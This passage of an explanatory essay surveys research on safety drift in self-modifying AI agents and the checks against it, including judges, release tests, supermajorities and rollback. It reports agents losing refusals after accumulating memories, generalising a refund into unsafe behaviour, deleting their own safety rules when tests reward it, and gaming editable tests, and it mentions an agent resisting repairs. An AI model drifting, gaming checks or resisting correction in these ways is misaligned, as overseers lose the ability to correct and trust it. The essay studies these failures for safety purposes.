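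The study measured the content of the prompts but didn't test how models behave when given them. It didn't compare early and late prompts on any standard test of safety or ability. Each condition had only three runs, so even the stopping rates are rough. Developers have since released newer models.

### When experience wears down caution

Studies that did measure behaviour are less reassuring. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for harmful changes that appear without an attacker as an agent improves itself. They looked for it in agents that updated their memory, weights, tools or working procedures.

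In the most striking case, a coding agent built on a large Qwen model worked through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and wrote notes on strategies that might help later. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4 percent of the requests without its notes and 54.4 percent with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

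The agent's weights were the same in both tests, so the notes caused the difference, but it isn't clear which part of them was responsible. Advice about finishing coding tasks may have led the agent to treat every request as another task to finish. A comparison with equally long notes on another subject would have helped to test this. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules, it refused 66.9 percent of the time, still far below its original rate.

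Memory could also cause harm suddenly. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved safely for the first 50 rounds, so a check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. It then gave a refund to a customer with an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. One misleading success caused most of the collapse. A gain slightly above 1 in every round wouldn't produce this pattern.

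Changes to the weights worked more gradually. Two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models set themselves coding problems and trained on their attempts to solve them. Over 200 steps, their scores on a safety test drifted downward, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's score only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

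Another agent redesigned its own working procedure to get better at programming. The new procedure was to write three solutions and choose among them, and with it the agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The harm was a side effect of selecting for detail. The final step tended to prefer the more detailed solution, which can be the more harmful one when the request is harmful.

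Tools caused trouble when an agent reused them in a new setting. One agent wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer records and later applied it to medical records. The program left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. In a set of 25 cases designed to reveal such problems, eight leading models created or reused tools unsafely about 65 percent of the time.

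### A comparison with agents that didn't change

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) paired each self-modifying agent with a copy that couldn't modify itself, because an agent that fails after changing itself might have failed anyway. The agents were personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each self-modifying agent completed five ordinary tasks and received feedback, then took five safety tests during which it could no longer change itself. The models were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

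The researchers searched for safety tests that the unchanging agent passed and the self-modifying one failed, rewriting each test up to five times to find one. The self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 tests and the unchanging ones failed none. Because of how the researchers chose the tests, this result doesn't show that the unchanging agents were safe in general.

A fairer comparison includes every version of the tests tried during the search. The self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32 percent, and the unchanging agents failed 833, or 24 percent. This gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it may be somewhat inflated because the search was designed to find tests that the self-modifying agent would fail.

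The agents also completed the task more often, in 47.2 percent of the final tests, up from 35.7 percent. Many failures occurred because an agent learned a lesson that was useful in one situation and applied it everywhere. For example, an assistant that learns to combine records from several sources for a medical appointment might do the same when an employer asks a question. Agents that could edit their tools failed most often, at 56 percent, compared with 39 percent for those that edited their instructions and 37 percent for those that edited their memory.

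Das and colleagues measured the result of five learning tasks only once. Their experiment is good evidence that self-modification can cause unsafe behaviour, but it can't show whether five more tasks would make that behaviour worse.

### Changing beliefs by talking and reading

An agent's past can influence it even if it saves nothing, because everything it has read or written in the current session is part of its context, the text it works from. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their opinions, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which a model's choice of action implied an opinion, such as picking a vegan restaurant. The table shows how often the answer or the implied opinion changed.

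| Model | Activity | Stated opinion changed (%) | Behaviour changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ten rounds of persuasion | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 | debate | 54.7 | 40.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| Grok-4 | reading | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | research | 9.5 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5 | research | 1.7 | 9.9 |

In the debates and persuasion, different models that often disagreed discussed moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. In the reading, models read political books and other texts of up to 80,000 words. They tended to move towards the politics of the texts, but many changes cancelled out. For example, reading changed 18.4 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's stated opinions, but the net movement towards the texts' politics was only about 4.5 points.

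Facts about the topic don't seem to explain the shifts in opinion. When Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question, the shifts did not consistently shrink. They suspect that the general framing of a long text matters more. That would be a worrying way to form opinions, though the test covered only ten political questions and two models.

During persuasion, the models' stated opinions changed early and then mostly levelled off, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. The researchers tested the models immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the changes would last. Starting a new conversation would normally remove them, but an agent that writes its new opinion into memory would keep it.

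### Why words and actions come apart

*The malleable mind* (2026), Geng's AIhub summary of the work, points out that an agent can deny having changed its position while making different choices than before.

A value such as helpfulness doesn't specify what counts as helping. The customer service agent could keep endorsing helpfulness while its memory led it to equate helping with giving refunds. If a researcher asked about its values after round 60, it might give the same answer as in round 1.

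The change may also be somewhere the agent doesn't check when it describes itself. One assistant in the SEABench tests wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have done so by default. The assistant's instructions could still require privacy, and its reasoning could look careful, but the tool would pass on the details unless asked to remove them.

Training has probably also given models much practice at answering direct questions about honesty or safety. They have had less practice with the particular mixture of notes, files and half-finished tasks that an agent faces after a month of work, so the agent's past influences its behavior more in that setting than when it answers direct questions.

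An agent's words can change more than its behaviour. GPT-5 changed its stated opinions more than its behaviour when another model tried to persuade it. GPT-4o rewrote its prompt 100 times without detecting any effect on its answers. An agent's stated values are therefore a poor guide to drift, since they can change more or less than its behaviour does.

### When models talk to themselves

In 2025, Anthropic reported that conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 tended to end in a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, then to spiritual imagery, symbols and near silence. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out* quotes the company's finding that this also happened within 50 turns in about 13 percent of tests that gave the model a specific, sometimes harmful, task or role.

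Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to repeatedly copying an image with AI, where a slight bias in each copy can end in a caricature. If two copies of Claude talk and each replies slightly more warmly than the message it received, both will be very warm after 30 turns. That would be amplification with a gain above 1, at least until the replies can't get any warmer.

Later experiments suggest that each model's conversations move toward their own kind of ending. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both sides were copies of the same model, conversations that began similarly diverged until each model's endings resembled one another more than they resembled any other model's. This also happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones.

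The models influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. In terms of the loop formula, each model seems to have a resting level that a conversation moves towards, so a trait can grow quickly at first and then level off.

The topic a model ends up on when it talks to itself also changes between versions. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises an experiment with 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4, in about 72 percent of conversations, and for Opus 4, in about 35 percent. Opus 4.6 most often ended up discussing whether it was performing, and Haiku 4.5 discussed the conversation itself. Something specific to the 2025 models, rather than self-conversation in general, pulled them towards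 mysticism.

Conversations that end in an extreme state aren't necessarily dangerous. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had copies of six models talk to each other for 60 messages, then asked them hazardous questions about subjects such as chemistry and biology. Several models besides Claude reached the blissful state. The share of safe answers rose after dialogue, and the safest answers followed conversations that had reached bliss.

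### Must a closed AI society lose its safety?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic, arguing in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of AI agents can't remain safe if it keeps evolving while cut off from outside correction. Their argument combines a proof, an assumption and some observations, which deserve different amounts of trust.

The proof uses a standard result from information theory. Let π\* be the ideal distribution of answers by human standards of safety, and let Θₜ be the state of all the agents at round *t*. If nothing from outside reaches the agents after the start, then

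*I*(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(π\*; Θₜ),

where *I* is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The agents can't learn anything new about human standards from one another.

This is correct, but it doesn't show that safety declines. The two sides of the formula can be equal, so the agents might keep everything they know indefinitely. The formula also describes only the information the agents contain, not how they use it. A student locked in an empty room can't learn a rule she never read, but she can remember the rules she knows and might get better at following them.

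Wang and colleagues add an assumption to get from "can't rise" to "will fall." If a round's training data contain nothing similar to some safe behaviour, they assume its probability shrinks on average by at least a fixed share, apart from a small error. With a share of one tenth, ten such rounds would leave about 35 percent of the original probability. The assumption is plausible for rare behaviours, which can vanish in the same way as rare words in model collapse. It is less plausible for behaviours the agents show all the time, since nearly every round's data would include them.

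Rare dangerous behaviours could disappear for the same reason. The paper's safety measure also counts any loss of variety among safe answers as a move away from the ideal. A model that answered every question with the same polite refusal would therefore score as very unsafe, though most people would consider it useless rather than dangerous.

The observations come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one case, an agent invented a lobster religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined and wrote scripture for it. The paper treats this as a shared hallucination, but the agents may have been playing along with a joke. In another, an agent posted what looked like a secret access key. The paper describes the replies as collusion, although some warned others not to use the key and advised replacing it. These are selected examples, with no count of how often such things happen. People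 also set up the agents and can give them instructions, so Moltbook isn't a closed society.

The paper's experiment is better evidence. In it, two self-improving systems built on Qwen3-8B ran for 20 rounds. One retrained its agents, and the other stored summaries of its agents' conversations. Both became easier to push into harmful answers and less accurate on a test of common misconceptions. In the retrained system, the average harmfulness of answers under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. The memory system resisted attacks for longer but lost accuracy faster, perhaps because its summaries passed on mistakes.

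That decline is real, but both designs that showed it used the same small model. The dialogues in the study by Lopez-Sola and colleagues also allowed no outside correction, yet the models gave safer answers afterward. Those models weren't retrained on what they had written, so the result doesn't refute a claim about continuous evolution, but it shows that isolating models from people doesn't by itself determine which way they drift.

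## Which checks stop drift, and what do they cost?

A check that works at one point in a self-modification loop may do nothing at another. Outside evidence can reduce a mistake the system already has, but restoring a saved copy can only bring back an earlier version, along with any mistakes it had.

| Check | Effect on the loop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence | lowers the gain by removing part of the old error each round | slow to collect, and scarce for values |
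| Independent judge | makes agreement with harmful traits more negative | rejects some good changes |
| Variety and dissent | keep up the spread | slower decisions, and bad options survive too |
| Test for every change | reduces the new error per round | blocks small improvements |
| Limit on total distance | stops drift at a fixed point, whatever the gain | protects the mistakes present at the start |
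| Power to undo | removes accumulated error but leaves the gain alone | can't reverse effects on the world |

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) sorts controls into four kinds: limits on what a system may change, tests before a change takes effect, independent approval, and records that make recovery possible. All four can stop or reverse a bad change, but they don't help a system find a better change, which takes evidence and variety.

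### Outside evidence

New observations reduce how much initial mistakes are amplified, as fresh images did for the image generators that Khelifa and colleagues studied. But someone has to gather them, for example by running a trial or interviewing customers, and they help only if their errors have a different source from the mistakes they are meant to correct. Dorothy Martin mistakenly took the arrival of two undercover observers as confirmation of her beliefs.

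A system that can edit its own tests has a related problem. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that its score may rise because the test changed, just as a school's grades may rise because it rewrote the final exam. To check for this, the paper suggests scoring one fixed set of candidates with the old test, the new test and a protected reference, much as the school could give both exams to the same class.

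### What a second judge is worth

Suppose a system proposes 100 changes to itself, and half of them are harmful. A judge passes 80 percent of the good changes and 40 percent of the harmful ones, so it accepts 40 good changes and 20 harmful ones. A third of the accepted changes are harmful. The table shows what happens if a second, equally accurate judge also has to approve each change.

| Judges | Good changes accepted | Harmful changes accepted | Harmful share |
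|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| Two with independent errors | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| Two with partly shared errors (correlation 0.56) | 36 | 15 | 29% |
| Two with the same blind spots | 40 | 20 | 33% |

The independent judge rejects 12 harmful changes that the other judge passed, but also eight good ones. A third independent judge would cut the harmful share to 11 percent, but only about half of the good changes would pass.

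The correlation of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time on one standard set of questions. However, all three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

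*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these three, that is about 1.4. The models came from different companies, so using several suppliers doesn't guarantee independence.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result with nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, while the same calculation for human annotators gave between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

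Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent, because they make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being worth 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

A judge can also fail without anyone noticing. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, examined a model that scored the variety of training data on a company's platform. It was instructed to lower the score if a few examples dominated the data, but it gave 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were, and reported no error. Two larger models did respond to the imbalance. An easy way to catch this failure is to remove the property the judge is supposed to measure and see whether the score changes.

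### A judge without opinions

A proof checker tests whether each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules, so it rejects a mistaken step however confident the writer was. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Claude wrote the proofs, and a small program, Rocq's kernel, checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes at 239 specific entry points for any input under 64 megabytes, in a model of one kind of computer. The libraries could still have other bugs.

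The checker also can't detect when a formal statement fails to match the intended claim. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). A language model translated the claim into formal language and made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the formal version of the false claim was provable.

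For values, most of the difficulty is in writing the specification. Before a checker could enforce "never mislead a user," developers would have to define misleading, and the definition would contain their own opinions or the model's. A checker can show that a program meets the definition, but it produces no error if the definition itself is wrong.

### Variety and dissent

Variety gives a judge more options but doesn't improve its judgment. The rule of spread times agreement implies that doubling the spread doubles the speed of correction under a good judge and the speed of drift under a bad one. Variety is therefore most useful alongside outside evidence or an independent judge.

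Groups get variety from people who disagree. When everyone already agrees, a group may appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared this with real disagreement. In some versions, the other participants knew whether the advocate believed the assigned position. Real dissenters led people to produce more and better solutions than any version of the devil's advocate, including one known to believe the assigned position.

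An earlier study found that devil's advocates mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. If that happened at every meeting, the exercise could worsen polarization. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking. Much of a majority's power comes from being unanimous, so a single challenger can free others to speak even if the challenger is wrong.

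These studies measured how well people solved problems, not whether groups drifted over many years. They suggest that organisations should recruit people who really disagree and make it safe for them to say so. Safety matters because objections can backfire, as Yamada's did when Mori answered with a harsher doctrine. If an organisation can't find people who disagree, rules for discussion may help, since they kept like-minded groups in Finland from polarising.

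### A test for every change

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proposes that developers write the test for each new ability in advance and confirm that the original safety conditions still hold. Writing the test in advance prevents them from choosing one that the new version happens to pass. Rechecking the safety conditions catches new abilities that break old safeguards.

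*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 683 papers, proposes a safety check every time an update changes an agent's state and another when the agent reuses what it saved. State here means anything that lasts and can influence later behaviour, such as a memory, a tool, a working procedure or a model's weights. In the survey's account, an agent changes its state by doing a task, getting feedback, generating possible updates, selecting one and saving it.

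The check on reuse matters because information that is harmless in one use can be dangerous in another. Suppose an assistant learns that a manager approved an invoice by email. This fact is true, and it is harmless as long as it applies only to that invoice. But if the assistant saves it as a general memory, it may start treating other emails as approvals. If it then builds a payment procedure on that memory, anyone who can imitate the manager's emails can get paid.

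Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish evidence that an update is useful from permission to use it more widely. The customer service agent that learned to give refunds had some evidence that refunds raised its ratings, but no authority to refund unreasonable requests. Checking that lesson when the agent saved it might have caught the problem before the agent applied the lesson to other customers.

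Checking every memory takes time, and someone or something must still judge each one. Updates that look harmless individually can also add up to a harmful change, so the survey recommends recording the whole sequence. It proposes a framework for studying safety rather than a tested defence. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether developers can repair everything an unsafe update has influenced, or whether the problem returns once the agent resumes learning.

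Stricter tests block more harmful edits, but also more good ones. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied agents whose instructions contained several overlapping safety rules. A lenient test accepted an edit if the agent solved more tasks than before in a batch of 40, while a strict test required a statistically significant improvement. When an edit deleted a safety rule, the lenient test accepted it 48 percent of the time and the strict test 4 percent. When an edit raised the true success rate by 7.5 percentage points, the lenient test accepted it 96 percent of the time and the strict test only 8 percent.

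A larger test could be less safe. In another setting, one safety rule made the agents fail some tasks, so deleting it really did improve their scores. The strict test kept all six agents protected when it had 20 tasks, but all six lost their protection when it had 40, because the larger test could detect the improvement. If a test rewards agents for dropping safeguards, measuring more accurately speeds up the drift. According to So and colleagues, putting the safety rules where the agent couldn't edit them preserved the overlapping protection.

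The strictest check would require a proof that each change is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a system with this check, the Gödel machine, in 2003. Moser and colleagues show that in the most general setting, requiring proof never lets a bad change through but misses infinitely many real improvements.

### Supermajorities

Amending a constitution often requires more than a simple majority. As *Measuring social consensus* (2024) notes, three quarters of the US states must ratify an amendment to the Constitution. Thirteen of the 50 can therefore block one.

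To see what a higher threshold does, suppose nine people vote independently on proposed changes, half of which are harmful. Each person has a 60 percent chance of supporting a good change and a 40 percent chance of supporting a harmful one.

| Votes needed | Good changes that pass | Harmful changes that pass | Harmful share of accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| 6 of 9 | 48% | 10% | 17% |
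| 7 of 9 | 23% | 3% | 10% |

Requiring seven of nine votes instead of five blocks most of the harmful changes that would otherwise have passed, but it also blocks more than two thirds of the good ones. The higher threshold would protect much less if all nine voters read the same newspaper.

A high threshold can also conflict with variety. *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (2026) simulated a legislature in which proposals needed two thirds of the votes. With enough independent members, the legislature passed almost nothing. The simulation doesn't show whether countries with strict amendment rules drift less. Courts can also reinterpret a constitution without amending it, so some of the drift may happen through reinterpretation instead.

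### A limit on total distance

Small changes can each pass a test and still add up. The agent in the Schelling shift example gave up 5 percent of its remaining commitment in each round. If it could never lose more than 10 percent of its original commitment, it would have to stop after two rounds.

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) recommends comparing an agent's behaviour with a baseline at regular intervals and raising an alert when the total deviation gets too large. Developers can also restart each round of training from the original model. In experiments by Roe and colleagues, this nearly eliminated the growth of traits under preference training.

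A distance limit doesn't need a judge that can tell good changes from bad ones, but it does need a good measure of distance. An agent's description of itself is a poor measure, because its words and behaviour can change separately. The limit also ignores the direction of change, so someone who went from unease about slavery to demanding abolition would trigger the same alert as someone who went from unease to owning slaves.

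### What undoing a change leaves behind

Wang and Qi tested whether developers can reverse a change to an agent's prompt. When they restored a saved copy of the old prompt, the agent's results matched its earlier ones as closely as two runs of an unchanged agent match each other. When a model had to reverse the edit by writing a new prompt without a saved copy, only about 82 percent of task outcomes matched the originals, compared with 98 percent for an unchanged agent.

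While the changes were in use, they altered the outcomes of 17 percent of tasks beyond normal variation, some for better and some for worse. Restoring the prompt doesn't recover a refund the agent has already paid. Wang and Qi therefore let a change go live without human approval only if the developers have kept the old version and measured how reliable the judge is.

Their agents had changed only their prompts. Tallam tested an agent that had also formed memories. The agent, based on GPT-4.1 mini, started with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that called for short, decisive answers. The agent then received five messages from a user who wanted speed and few caveats, and it could save memories of them. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model rated how decisive the agent's answers were,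 from 1 to 7.

| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.0 |
| Edited | none | 7.0 |
| Edited | saved | 7.0 |
| Original restored | kept | 5.4 |

The edit had raised the score by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points (68 percent) remained after the restoration. The experiment was tiny, with one model family, five training messages and five test questions, and it used a model as the judge. It also had no control agent that kept its original description while receiving the same five messages. One of those messages asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness, so part of the remaining shift may just be the agent following a user's request.

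Deleting the memories might not have been enough either. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes harmful skills that survived after someone removed the records they came from. A full undo therefore has to reverse both the change and everything the agent built from it. Even then, if the judge stays the same, a loop with a gain of 1.2 will start drifting again from wherever the undo leaves it.

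### Protecting the original mistake

Any check that keeps a system near its starting point also protects the mistakes it started with. The US Constitution, for example, was written so that one part was harder to change than the rest. Until 1808, no amendment could allow Congress to ban the import of slaves.

The loop formula can show the trade-off. Suppose a check moves the system a share *r* of the way back to its starting point in every round. Then

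next error = (1 − *r*) × gain × present error + *r* × starting error.

The table shows where the error ends up if it starts at 0.1 and the rounds add no new errors.

| Pull back to the start each round | Loop with gain 1.2 | Loop with gain 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| none | keeps growing | 0 |
| a fifth | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| half | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| all the way | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A strong pull towards the starting point prevents a disaster in the amplifying loop, but in the correcting loop it preserves most of an error that would otherwise have disappeared. Developers who don't know the gain can't tell which effect the pull is having. Outside evidence avoids this trade-off because it pulls the system towards the truth, so it is the best check where it is available, which is mostly for beliefs about facts.

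### How the three views would strike the balance

People who expect mistakes to compound would set strict limits early, while they still trust whatever judges the system's changes. In the murder-pill thought experiment, Gandhi does this by giving his valuables to a friend before he takes the first pill, to be destroyed if he goes past his limit. People who set such limits would accept locking in some mistakes to avoid much larger ones, and would want changes judged by something the system can't modify.

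People who expect reflection to correct values would worry more about those locked-in mistakes, so they would focus on evidence, variety and time to think, and keep distance limits loose. Someone who expects an agent only to preserve its goals has little reason to want extra protection for those goals.

If the outcome depends on the judge and the options, developers should measure both before choosing a check. A loop whose judge favors cautious answers may need no limit on recklessness. If the judge favors reckless answers, replacing it would help more than frequently undoing changes. Measuring first probably takes the fewest resources, but it works only for traits that somebody has thought to measure. A strict limit on total change may also catch drift in other traits.

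The case for leaving correction to people outside the system is strongest when the agent is good at protecting its goals. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent resists repairs to a mistaken utility function, so the repair can't depend on the agent's consent. A wrongly rejected change can also usually be tried again later, while a wrongly accepted one may be permanent if it removes the power to undo it. Moser and colleagues note that their impossibility theorem covers only automatic checks, not those that involve a person, so it leaves open whether people will judge well.

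Outside review is slow, and the reviewers may share the system's mistakes, especially if it learned its values from them. If an AI trained on the respectable opinions of 1750 had concluded that slavery should be abolished, its reviewers would probably have restored an earlier version. They could have changed their minds later, but people would have remained enslaved in the meantime.
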